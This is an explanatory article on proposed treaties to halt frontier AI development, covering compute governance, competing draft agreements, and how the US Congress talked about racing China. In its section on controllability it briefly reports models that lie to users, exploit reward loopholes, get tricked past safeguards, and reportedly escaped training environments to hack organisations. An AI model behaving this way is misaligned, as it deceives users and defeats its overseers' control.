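# A global treaty to halt frontier AI, and the US Congress's turn from racing China toward seeking an agreement

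## What does it mean to halt frontier AI by treaty?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A treaty to halt frontier AI would commit governments to stop companies, laboratories and their own agencies from making such models more capable, for a fixed time or until the parties agree it is safe to resume. No such treaty exists. Its advocates mostly fear that some developer will build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Until mid-2026, members of the US Congress spoke of AI almost entirely as a race with China. From September 2026, a growing number of them asked for an agreement with Beijing, though most wanted much less than a halt.

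A treaty can halt the development of stronger AI while leaving people the AI they already use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the US nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft agreement that would let existing models keep running but stop developers from training stronger ones. Such a treaty therefore has to control the process of making a model.

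### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers gather and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and train the network on it. Whenever the network makes a mistake, such as guessing the wrong next word in a sentence, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess.

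This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which comes next, developers give the model more examples from fields where they want it to do well. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer, or mathematics and code that pass a program's checks.

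Most language models used to get about 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more computing in post-training. That work led to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use. A treaty that covered only pre-training would therefore leave developers free to improve models by a method they already use.

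Developers who have fallen behind can also use distillation, a cheaper method that trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself. Under a halt, it would help laggards catch up to the leader without helping the leader advance.

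### Why governments would count chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these four inputs as targets for government control in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that compute is much the easiest to govern. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and free countries rightly limit how far the state may supervise what people think about and whom they work with.

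Chips are physical objects. An owner can refuse to let others use them, an inspector can count them, and their specifications show how much computing they can do. They are also housed together in buildings that are hard to overlook. Amazon runs one of the largest AI data centres for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. (Analysts compare computing power by converting other chips into "H100-equivalents".) Very few firms can make the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on one Dutch supplier, ASML, for its most advanced machines, and new factories take years to build. By May 2026, chip production was limiting how fast the industry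 could add computing power, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

Chips are only comparatively easy to count, and the count is far from exact. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and finding one does not reveal what its chips are doing. Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Partly for that reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on searching for secret buildings.

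### Training compute

The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

Outsiders can estimate the computation used in a training run in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The second is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually achieved, and the length of the run. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large runs commonly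 achieve around 40% of that. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about a month to repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need nearly two years for xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the details needed to confirm this. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

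Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for the weaker GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that came close to the frontier when it appeared in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. Such cases reflect algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP today would need under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, so freezing compute alone would not stop capabilities from advancing. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as large training runs.

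### From a hotline to an open-ended halt

People who call for "an AI agreement with China" may mean any of half a dozen things, and some of these would require a government to give up much more than others.

| Request | What the parties would do | What a country gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and an incident hotline | Meet regularly and warn each other quickly when something goes wrong | Some secrecy about its own accidents |
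| Safety-standards agreement | Follow common rules on testing, incident reporting or human control, with no limit on capability | The freedom to cut those corners, and a little speed |
| Slowdown, or pacing | Limit how fast capabilities grow | Part of its lead, or of its chance to catch up |
| Pause | Stop making frontier AI more capable until a date or until they meet a condition | All progress at the frontier in the meantime |
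| Superintelligence ban | Forbid superintelligence, while weaker systems may still advance | The greatest prize of the race, and whatever power would come with it |
| Open-ended halt | Stop making frontier AI more capable, with no end date | Stronger models for perhaps decades, and much privacy from inspectors |

Two countries could set up a hotline and still race as hard as before. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. A hotline is still worth having because it can stop an accident from turning into a crisis.

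Agreements on safety standards are the type most likely to be mistaken for a halt. A government can promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons, or to test whether each model can help someone build bioweapons, and still train the largest model it can afford. But a safety standard can amount to a pause in practice if the parties forbid training any model that has not passed a given test and no developer knows how to pass it.

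To agree on a slowdown, the parties must choose something to measure and set a limit on it. Training compute is one candidate, and Sastry and colleagues list the overall pace of AI progress among the things governments could change by controlling chips. For example, if training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase 125-fold in three years, while a cap of twofold a year would limit the increase to eightfold. The leading country would keep its lead, so a slowdown would be easier for it to accept than for the countries behind it.

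How a pause ends determines how much it differs from an open-ended halt. With an end date in the treaty, every party knows the most it can lose. A pause that lasts until some condition is met could be much longer, depending on how demanding the condition is. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might wait until researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and there are strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year stop could reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. A "pause until it is safe" on those terms might last for decades, so a legislator who supports one may be asking for far more than a colleague who wants a two-year stop.

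A superintelligence ban is hard to place in this order. On paper it rules out more than any pause, but in the short run it could restrict almost nothing, because a company without a superintelligence could carry on as before until regulators judged that it was getting close. Nobody can say beforehand which training run would cross the line, so Scher and colleagues set their limit on new training well short of it, below the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1. The title of their draft refers to preventing superintelligence, but its terms amount to a halt on nearly all frontier development. Anyone comparing proposals has to read the operative clauses, because the word "ban" or "pause" in a title shows very little about what a proposal would restrict.

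The proposal's supporters acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They also accept that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does. These drawbacks are hard to dismiss as industry scaremongering because the proposal's own supporters list them. Whether a halt is worth them depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is without it.

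### Two countries, many countries, or all of them

Any of these commitments could take one of three forms. In a bilateral deal, the United States and China would each bind themselves and the companies under their control, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they gave up a class of missiles in 1987. A multilateral treaty is open to more states but binds only those that join. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. In a globally enforced regime, members also undertake to stop outsiders. They might deny outsiders chips, impose sanctions on them or, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. Because these measures would target states that never consented, the regime would depend on its members' power at least as much as on treaty law.

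The United States and China dominate the discussion because they build most of the notable models and hold most of the hardware. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, and five from third-placed South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Scher and colleagues also expect that the two countries together could draw in nearly every other state through their influence and offers of security and access to AI infrastructure.

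How much a narrower deal would achieve is debatable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the frontier as it stood, and according to the draft, nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. A third country would also need to obtain the chips. More than four-fifths of recent AI compute is on American or Chinese soil, so a bilateral halt backed by tight export controls might hold for longer than two years, at least while frontier training still takes tens of thousands of chips. Algorithmic progress weakens that protection, so other countries would eventually matter to a halt meant to last decades.

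## Who has proposed a halt, and on what grounds?

Researchers and technologists first called for a pause in large numbers in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), they asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the early signers (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*), and the total eventually passed 31,000. No leading lab paused, and Musk's company, xAI, later trained Grok 4. Scher and colleagues note that Musk has indicated that others would build superintelligence anyway.

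The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories include the heads of three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and US Representative Ted Lieu also signed. The statement proposes no policy. Someone can sign it and still want to build superintelligence before a less careful rival does, so a signature is good evidence that a person is worried about AI, but not that they support a halt.

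The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a new statement calling for a ban on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signers listed in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; five Nobel laureates; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI's index later showed 134,015 signatures.

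The signers disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The text can be read either way because it leaves open who would judge whether the conditions hold. The condition of public buy-in also goes beyond safety, because voters could keep a system banned even after scientists had agreed that it was controllable.

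Alongside the statement, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to include everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development, but whether people support the status quo is a different question from whether they want a race. The 64% is still a large majority, though people answering a pollster do not have to weigh what they would lose under a ban.

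### From statements to treaty drafts

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft agreement on 18 November 2025. Two months earlier, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which puts a 15-seat council in charge. In the November draft, the council starts with only the United States and China and decides unanimously, so neither government could be outvoted. This arrangement is less fair to other countries but probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

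MIRI's staff do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a possible path in which the United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after taking these steps. A legislator who asks for a hotline with Beijing may therefore want the same next step as MIRI but have a completely different final goal.

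Several groups lobby politicians for a ban. ControlAI has gathered support in Canada from Conservative and independent MPs, several senators and the Bloc Québécois, and wants Canada to negotiate an international prohibition. Its founder called for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI lab employees signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although some company leaders called for a slowdown in September.

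MIRI's draft is one of several competing proposals. Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the time MIRI chose the same limit, algorithmic progress had made it more permissive.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that developers could by default go on training large models, unless government safety institutes judged a particular model's risk unacceptable. *AI 2040*, by the US nonprofit AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay is closer to a slowdown than to the "temporary pause" Semafor called it, since the economy might double in size every year while the deal was in force, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.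 *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is a plan for countries that cannot win the race to build it and do not want to wait for the countries that might.

| Proposal | Goal | What sets off the restriction | Duration | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | No human-level AI or superintelligence until it is safe | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Until an international agency has compelling evidence of safety | Any state that joins |
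| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | No model with unacceptable risk | A finding by safety institutes against a particular model | As long as the finding stands | Must include the US and China |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | No superintelligence until it is safe | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, or restricted research | Possibly decades | The US and China first, then as many as possible |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | A slower, verified approach to superintelligence | A US–China deal on pace | Until about 2040 | The US and China, then other major powers |
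| *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* | Pressure on superpowers to accept limits | Members reach 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population | Depends on the limits it is used to enforce | Middle powers first |

The choice between a conditional pause and a general halt depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a dangerous model in time. Scholefield and colleagues concede that tests of AI models are immature, and quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. This is a problem for a treaty that leaves the decision to safety institutes. MIRI's low limit avoids the problem but would ban many harmless models. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating anywhere between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range that suggests nobody knows at what scale models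 become dangerous.

### The argument for stopping together

Most of these proposals rest on some version of the following argument.

1. Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed soon.
2. Nobody knows how to control it reliably, so building it carries a serious risk of human extinction.
3. If one company or country stops alone, others will carry on and build it.
4. So everyone able to build it has to stop together.

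### Is superintelligence near?

Several AI companies have announced that they aim to build superintelligence, but it is less clear when they might succeed. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think such AI could then produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

Hardin, who works for FLI, says leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, it arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing. Both groups campaign to stop or slow development, which makes these dates less useful as independent evidence. Scholefield and colleagues, who also want a treaty, acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely a loss of human control is and how soon it could happen.

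Recent progress favours the earlier dates for superintelligence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a summer of extraordinary leaps in capability. But the speed of progress does not show how much further there is to go. If superintelligence is still decades away, a halt now would give up years of useful progress to prevent a danger that a later halt might also prevent.

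MIRI answers that a later halt may be impossible, because nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear and chips spread further every year. An essay in Persuasion adds that better algorithms and hardware could, within a few years, make AI projects too small for inspectors to find. This is a good argument for tracking chips now but a weaker one for stopping training now, because governments could build the means to stop training and use them later.

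### Can anyone control it?

Developers cannot edit a model's weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues cite current failures as a sign of how far developers still have to go. Users can still trick models into producing what developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie to users or find loopholes that earn a reward without doing the task. By August 2026 there were worse examples. A House member's press release, *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), refers to OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations.

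None of this shows that present models could cause a catastrophe, and a worrying test result would not either. Scholefield and colleagues report the argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a bioweapon. Miotti and co-author Akash Wasil would therefore put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to produce evidence that a model is safe. With tests this immature, whichever side bears that burden will usually lose, so the case for a halt depends heavily on who bears it.

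The best hope for opponents of a halt is that AI will do the safety research itself. OpenAI disbanded a team that had this goal, but Anthropic's alignment researchers are still pursuing it. Scher and colleagues grant that the approach might work if developers became much more careful, but they object that no company has published a detailed plan. Early systems may not be trustworthy enough to do the work, and systems that can solve the hardest problems may already be dangerous.

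The size of the risk is mostly a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome, but its case for a treaty does not depend on everyone agreeing. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators in fields such as nuclear power guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from designs and operating records, and no such records exist for superintelligence.

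### Does everyone have to stop?

Some of the best evidence that stopping alone is hard comes from the labs' own staff. Axios reported in July a growing consensus among American AI developers that progress may need to slow but that no single lab can risk slowing down first. Countries face a similar problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If the United States stopped alone, China might need somewhat longer than that to catch up, but it would not take decades. The extra delay would come from China having no new American releases to copy, since copying is part of how it catches up.

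If the danger is real, that makes a joint agreement necessary, but it does not show that the agreement should be a halt. The AI Futures Project accepts nearly every step of the argument but favors a verified slowdown. Its researchers think people cannot delay superintelligence forever but can use about ten years to prepare for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The case for MIRI's treaty also depends on believing that ten years would be too short, that the parties could detect cheating, and that countries outside the treaty would not take over the race. On the last point, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could hold back countries that don't join.

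### Jobs, weapons and concentrated power

Many people who back a prohibition worry about things other than extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the 2025 statement's demand in a long list about jobs, children, monopolies and civil liberties. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed the declaration. Scher and colleagues welcome such allies and note that a halt would also reduce unemployment, misuse and instability between states.

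The treaty is a poor way to protect jobs. It would stop companies from training models that could replace more workers, but employers could keep replacing people with existing models. Governments can raise taxes and retrain and compensate workers without China's agreement, and mass unemployment, however cruel, can be reversed. It would be hard to justify inspectors in every data centre, let alone military strikes on illegal ones, just to protect jobs.

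The risk of weapons is a stronger reason for international action, because a pathogen made with the help of a badly regulated model in one country can kill people in all the others. But a model may be able to help a terrorist long before it approaches superintelligence. An agreement aimed at weapons would overlap only partly with MIRI's draft, because it would have to cover small, specialised biology models and the release of existing ones, while MIRI's draft deliberately allows narrow scientific AI.

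Concern about concentrated power comes closest to justifying a ban on superintelligence itself, because it applies even to an AI that obeys its owners perfectly. Scher and colleagues suggest that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built. But a halt would also concentrate power, since it would gather AI chips into monitored sites and give two governments a veto over their use. The AI Futures Project prefers to spread development across more companies and countries, which would make a strict halt harder to police.

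These differences would matter again when the parties discussed ending the agreement. Finke points out that signatories must agree on both the limit and their reasons for it, because those reasons determine what would count as success. A government that joined out of fear of losing control might want to resume development once researchers had solved alignment, but one that joined to protect jobs would have no reason to agree.

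## How did Congress speak of AI and China before September 2026?

While campaigners were drafting treaties, most members of Congress who spoke about AI and China described a race, in which the main aim of AI policy was to stay ahead of China. This race framing predates ChatGPT. Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing in 2016 by warning against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

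By the end of 2024, senators were using the language of competition even in the title of an AI safety bill. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) came from two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent, led by Senator Mitt Romney. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review the largest models before release, chiefly for whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The office would have reviewed only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's threshold. The sponsors also wrote that American companies should be able to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries. Either they saw no conflict between these aims, or they thought a safety office would win more support if they presented it as a way to preserve American dominance.

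*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP on 25 June 2025. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected the first country to build superintelligence to become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else.

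Members raised safety often that morning, but several worried that it might make the country lose the race. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the United States down. "Absolutely," said Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed and said that cars sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. The comparison works for faults that customers notice and will pay to avoid, but less well for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product.

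By January 2026, talk of an AI race with China was so common that some members had tired of it. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the country was in an "AI arms race with China", a remark Roll Call considered routine. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that colleagues kept repeating the line without a strategy.

### What members used the race to justify

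Members of Congress used the race with China to argue for very different policies. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted to mine more American coal because China was building new coal plants, while Torres cited China's lead in building power capacity as a reason to keep tax credits for clean energy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, used the competition to defend federal research grants and foreign-born scientists. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

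Republicans most often invoked the race with China to argue for light regulation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a private sector free of red tape, and Guthrie compared American permitting with how fast China builds railways. He made his "arms race" remark while his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries that supply chipmakers. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, several Republicans argued that restricting American companies too tightly could help their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

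The same reasoning could support overriding state AI laws, though a member could believe in the race and still oppose doing so. In June 2025, while Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI regulation, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the witnesses at Moolenaar's hearing how the issue affected the contest with China. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies, but that the public also wanted federal guardrails. Clark also preferred a federal law, but wanted states to remain able to act in case Congress never passed one. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed with Clark.

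Chip controls had much broader support, and their backers in both parties were opposing President Trump, who had approved limited sales of Nvidia chips to China. Lawmakers had already failed to get one set of restrictions, the GAIN AI Act, into the 2025 defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then announced plans for a ban on selling certain chips to China. She was working on the ban with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican.

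They introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April with two more senators from each party. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, the bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, require the government to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing sales of other advanced chips to countries of concern, and speed up exports to allies. On 21 April, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two Republican House chairmen had credited export controls with strengthening America's advantage in the "AI Arms Race".

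The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the subject on 11 June, with "American Dominance" in its title. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported Banks as saying that no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI. Warren agreed about the chips but spent at least as long on jobs, electricity bills and the industry's debts. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she asked the chairman, Tim Scott, to move three bipartisan bills that month, and he responded by asking whether she would yield the rest of her time. The bills were the OVERWATCH Act; the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment; and the Chip Security Act, on tracking smuggled chips.

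None of these bills called for an agreement with China, but the Chip Security Act might have made an agreement easier to check. It would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, which inspectors under a treaty would also want to know.

### Mark Beall's two races

Beall offered Moolenaar's committee a way to keep racing China while still talking to Beijing. He had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He testified that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he called great-power politics "played with new pieces". The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time, because people might lose control of what they built.

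The two call for different policies because different countries lose in each. If a Chinese company wins a contract in Brazil, an American rival loses it, so neither government gains by holding back. If a laboratory in Beijing loses control of a superintelligence, Americans are in danger too, and China's leaders have the same reason to fear an accident in California. At the hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether another country's loss of control could threaten the world even if the United States had its own systems in order.

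In Beall's account, a member of Congress could vote for every chip control and still support a narrow agreement on superintelligence. He supported measures that hawks would like, such as deregulation, faster military use of AI and an end to Chinese access to American technology. He also urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test models for loss of control. He said the United States must consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and that any deal would depend on verification.

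In his written statement to the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He left both remarks out of his spoken opening and talked about "guardrails", perhaps because he thought his audience was not ready for a treaty.

The distinction is harder to draw in practice than it was in his testimony. The same companies use the same chips to compete for customers and to pursue superintelligence, so limiting one would affect the other. The distinction also depends on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Torres thought the first country to build one would rule the century, which would make it the greatest prize of the ordinary contest. Beall himself warned especially about a hostile nation building one first, which gives the United States a reason to hurry.

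Members drew different conclusions from the same danger. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall what line China must not cross. Beall named AI that can build its own successors, because the danger started there. Moran agreed that this was a critical line and said that America had to win the race. A month later, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford* (2025), chairman Rick Crawford treated the point Beall feared as a goal, saying that laboratories might soon achieve self-improving AI and that the United States "must reach this threshold first".

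Moulton came closest to taking up the diplomatic half of the argument. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions to limit what adversaries could do with AI "at the extremes", and was thinking mainly of autonomous weapons. He also insisted that the United States had to win the race, because it would be hard to set rules while behind. Mahnken replied that the world was very far from such an agreement because nobody knew how AI would develop.

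### Fears of catastrophe, and a meeting with Chinese scientists

In April 2026 some members voiced fears that had little to do with losing to China. Anthropic had just restricted access to a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) also reports that Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people, and that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time.

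Members' worries about AI ranged from deepfake pornography to federal workers' chatbots, but they were not yet demanding talks with Beijing. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told Crane's colleagues that he did not expect AI to kill anyone in the room, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Beall, who was also there, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge.

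Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, made that demand two weeks later. On 29 April he held a panel at the Capitol with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese researchers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Krueger thought laboratories could build superintelligence within five years. Xue accepted that the two countries were rivals but wanted "safe zones" where they could cooperate on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

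The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* called Sanders the only prominent politician then seeking serious international cooperation on the danger from AI. The magazine favours diplomacy, so it had no obvious reason to understate how many other politicians shared his position.

Critics attacked the event before it began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by a Chinese ministry and that Zeng has ties to it. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders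 convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

The accusations then grew. Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) that Beijing appeared to be working through Sanders to hold back American data centres. In June, Guthrie and two other House Republicans asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign influence campaigns against American AI. Their sources included a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that counted Sanders's panel as part of such a campaign, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026).

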